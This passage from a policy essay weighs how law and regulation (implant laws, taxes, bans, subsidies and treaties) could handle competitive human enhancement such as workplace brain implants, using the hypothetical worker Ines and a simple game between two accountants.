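Suppose Ines's manager drops the target of 55 claims and never mentions implants, but for three years everyone she promotes has one. She may favor people with implants, perhaps because she thinks they're more committed. Or she may be promoting whoever settles the most claims, and those people all happen to have implants.

| Rule | She favours implants as such | She rewards the most claims settled |
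|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | No | No |
| State privacy laws on neural data | No | No |
| California's AB 1883 | Only if the firm collects data from the implants | Only if the firm collects data from the implants |
| California's implant law | Probably, if a brain implant is an "identification device" | Arguable |
| Washington's implant law | Doubtful, since she never asked | Very doubtful |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes, but it isn't binding | Only if competition is "indirect pressure" |
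| Ban on heritable editing | No | No |

California's implant law comes closest. Its definition of coercion covers making a promotion depend on having an implant. It is less clear whether a brain implant is an "identification device", which the law defines as anything capable of transmitting personal information, including any unique personal identifier. An implant that sends data to its user's phone under a serial number linked to her name might qualify, and courts must interpret the law liberally to protect bodily integrity. But Ines, who has no implant, would have no clear right to damages, while a colleague who had the operation to get promoted would have a much better claim.

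Washington gives Ines the right to sue but defines a chip more narrowly. The chip must contain a unique number and personal information that an external scanner can read, a definition that fits an identity chip better than a device that streams brain signals.

Older discrimination law might offer more protection to some workers who refuse implants, but it doesn't protect Ines's reason, which is simply that she doesn't want anyone operating on her brain. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, describes a jury verdict of $600,000 for a man who refused his employer's hand scanner because he believed it was the biblical "mark of the beast". A worker with a religious objection to implants could make a similar claim, and so could one whose medical condition ruled out surgery.

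If the manager can show that she promotes the fastest assessors, almost none of these legal protections apply. SB 947, another new California law, stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but it wouldn't help here because a human manager makes the decision and nobody is dismissed. The easiest reform would be to extend the implant laws to every device in the body and let people who refuse one sue. The manager could then no longer favour people for having implants, but she could still promote the fastest assessors.

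### Banning what is mainly positional

Sparrow argues that people could rationally prefer a world where nobody could buy certain enhancements, which is a reason to ban them. In the accountants' game, a ban would leave Clara and Ruth with 3 each instead of 2, counting the 1 that each has even without the promotion. It would also address the pressure that the other rules miss, because Ines couldn't fall behind colleagues with implants if implants were illegal.

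Few enhancements are positional for everyone who uses them. A memory drug that wins one worker a promotion may also treat another person's early dementia. A ban would therefore need an exemption for patients, and healthy people would look for a doctor willing to diagnose them. A strict regulator would turn away some real patients, and a lax one would let many healthy people get the drug.

A tax is less blunt, because someone who gained a lot from the enhancement itself would still buy it, and patients could be exempt. Enhancement costs each accountant 1 and improves her prospects by 2, so any tax above 1 would make declining the better choice whatever her rival did. But a tax deters a poor accountant more than a rich one, so it could leave only the rich enhancing, and they would then come out ahead instead of losing along with everyone else.

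Rules inside a particular contest seem more promising. Sports bodies already ban drugs that remain legal elsewhere, and allow exceptions for athletes who need them as medicine. A university could do the same for an entrance exam. Such rules need an organiser who can set them and test for the enhancement. A urine test can detect a stimulant, but no test could detect embryo selection. The rules also would not work in a labour market, which has no organiser.

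### Paying for everybody

If the danger is that only the rich can afford to keep up, the government could pay for enhancement. This would suit an enhancement that is as cheap, safe and lasting as literacy.

Suppose an implant that needs replacing costs $40,000, about the same as replacing an obsolete spinal stimulator. Giving one to each of roughly 170 million American workers would cost $6.8 trillion. Replacing them every ten years would cost $680 billion a year, and if they went out of date in five years, as Sparrow supposes, it would cost twice that. Mass production would lower the price, but faster progress would shorten the time between replacements.

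Free provision can also start a race that the price was preventing. Suppose the prize is worth only 1, and an enhancement with no absolute benefit has a price of 0.6 and side effects as bad as losing 0.4. Neither accountant would take it, because the total burden of 1 exceeds the 0.5 it adds to her prospects. If the government covers the price, each accountant bears only the 0.4 and takes it. Neither gains an advantage, both have the side effects, and taxpayers have paid for the enhancements. People who decline for reasons other than price would also be under more pressure, because more of their competitors would be enhanced.

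### A right to live and work unenhanced

In 2007 a Californian, Fred Hall, proposed a constitutional amendment to protect people who refuse an implanted device, but it never got onto the ballot. *Prohibition on Placing Information or Identification Device Under the Skin of Humans* (2007), which also covered animals, would have made it illegal to deny anyone employment, education, insurance, health care or a licence for refusing. California's actual law hardly protects people who refuse.

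Such a right is realistic for public services. A tax office that redesigned its forms for people with brain interfaces could keep the old forms for everyone else, much as Denmark exempts some people from digital post. The cost is modest while many people need the old forms, but the cost per user rises as their number falls.

Jobs are harder, because if slower workers have a right not to lose out, somebody else has to pay for their slowness. The 20 assessors in Ines's office would settle 1,200 claims a day if they all had implants. If five refused and settled 42 each, the office would settle 1,110, or 7.5% fewer. A firm could absorb that loss if all its rivals had to follow the same rule, but not easily if an insurer abroad didn't. If half the staff refused, the loss would be 15%. Governments could cover the difference with a wage subsidy, which is probably the most concrete form that Dean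 Ball's protection for people who decline could take. The subsidy would have to grow as the implants improved, and it wouldn't help Ines once AI could settle claims more cheaply than anyone, with or without an implant.

### Limits between countries

International limits would answer the strongest argument against national ones, that the enhancements and the jobs will move abroad. But each government would gain by cheating, just as each accountant would gain by breaking the promise to abstain. An army could hide implants in a few hundred soldiers far more easily than it could hide a missile. A broad treaty on brain interfaces would also harm patients, because it would restrict the same devices that let paralysed people speak.

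Heritable enhancement is the better candidate for a ban. Much of the law already exists, no adult patient would lose a treatment, and a country that cheated would wait about twenty years for any advantage, which would give its rivals time to find out and respond. The case for a ban is weaker when parents carry a serious genetic disease and have no healthy embryos to choose from, so a treaty would do better to prohibit enhancement and allow treatment, if its drafters could agree on the line between them.
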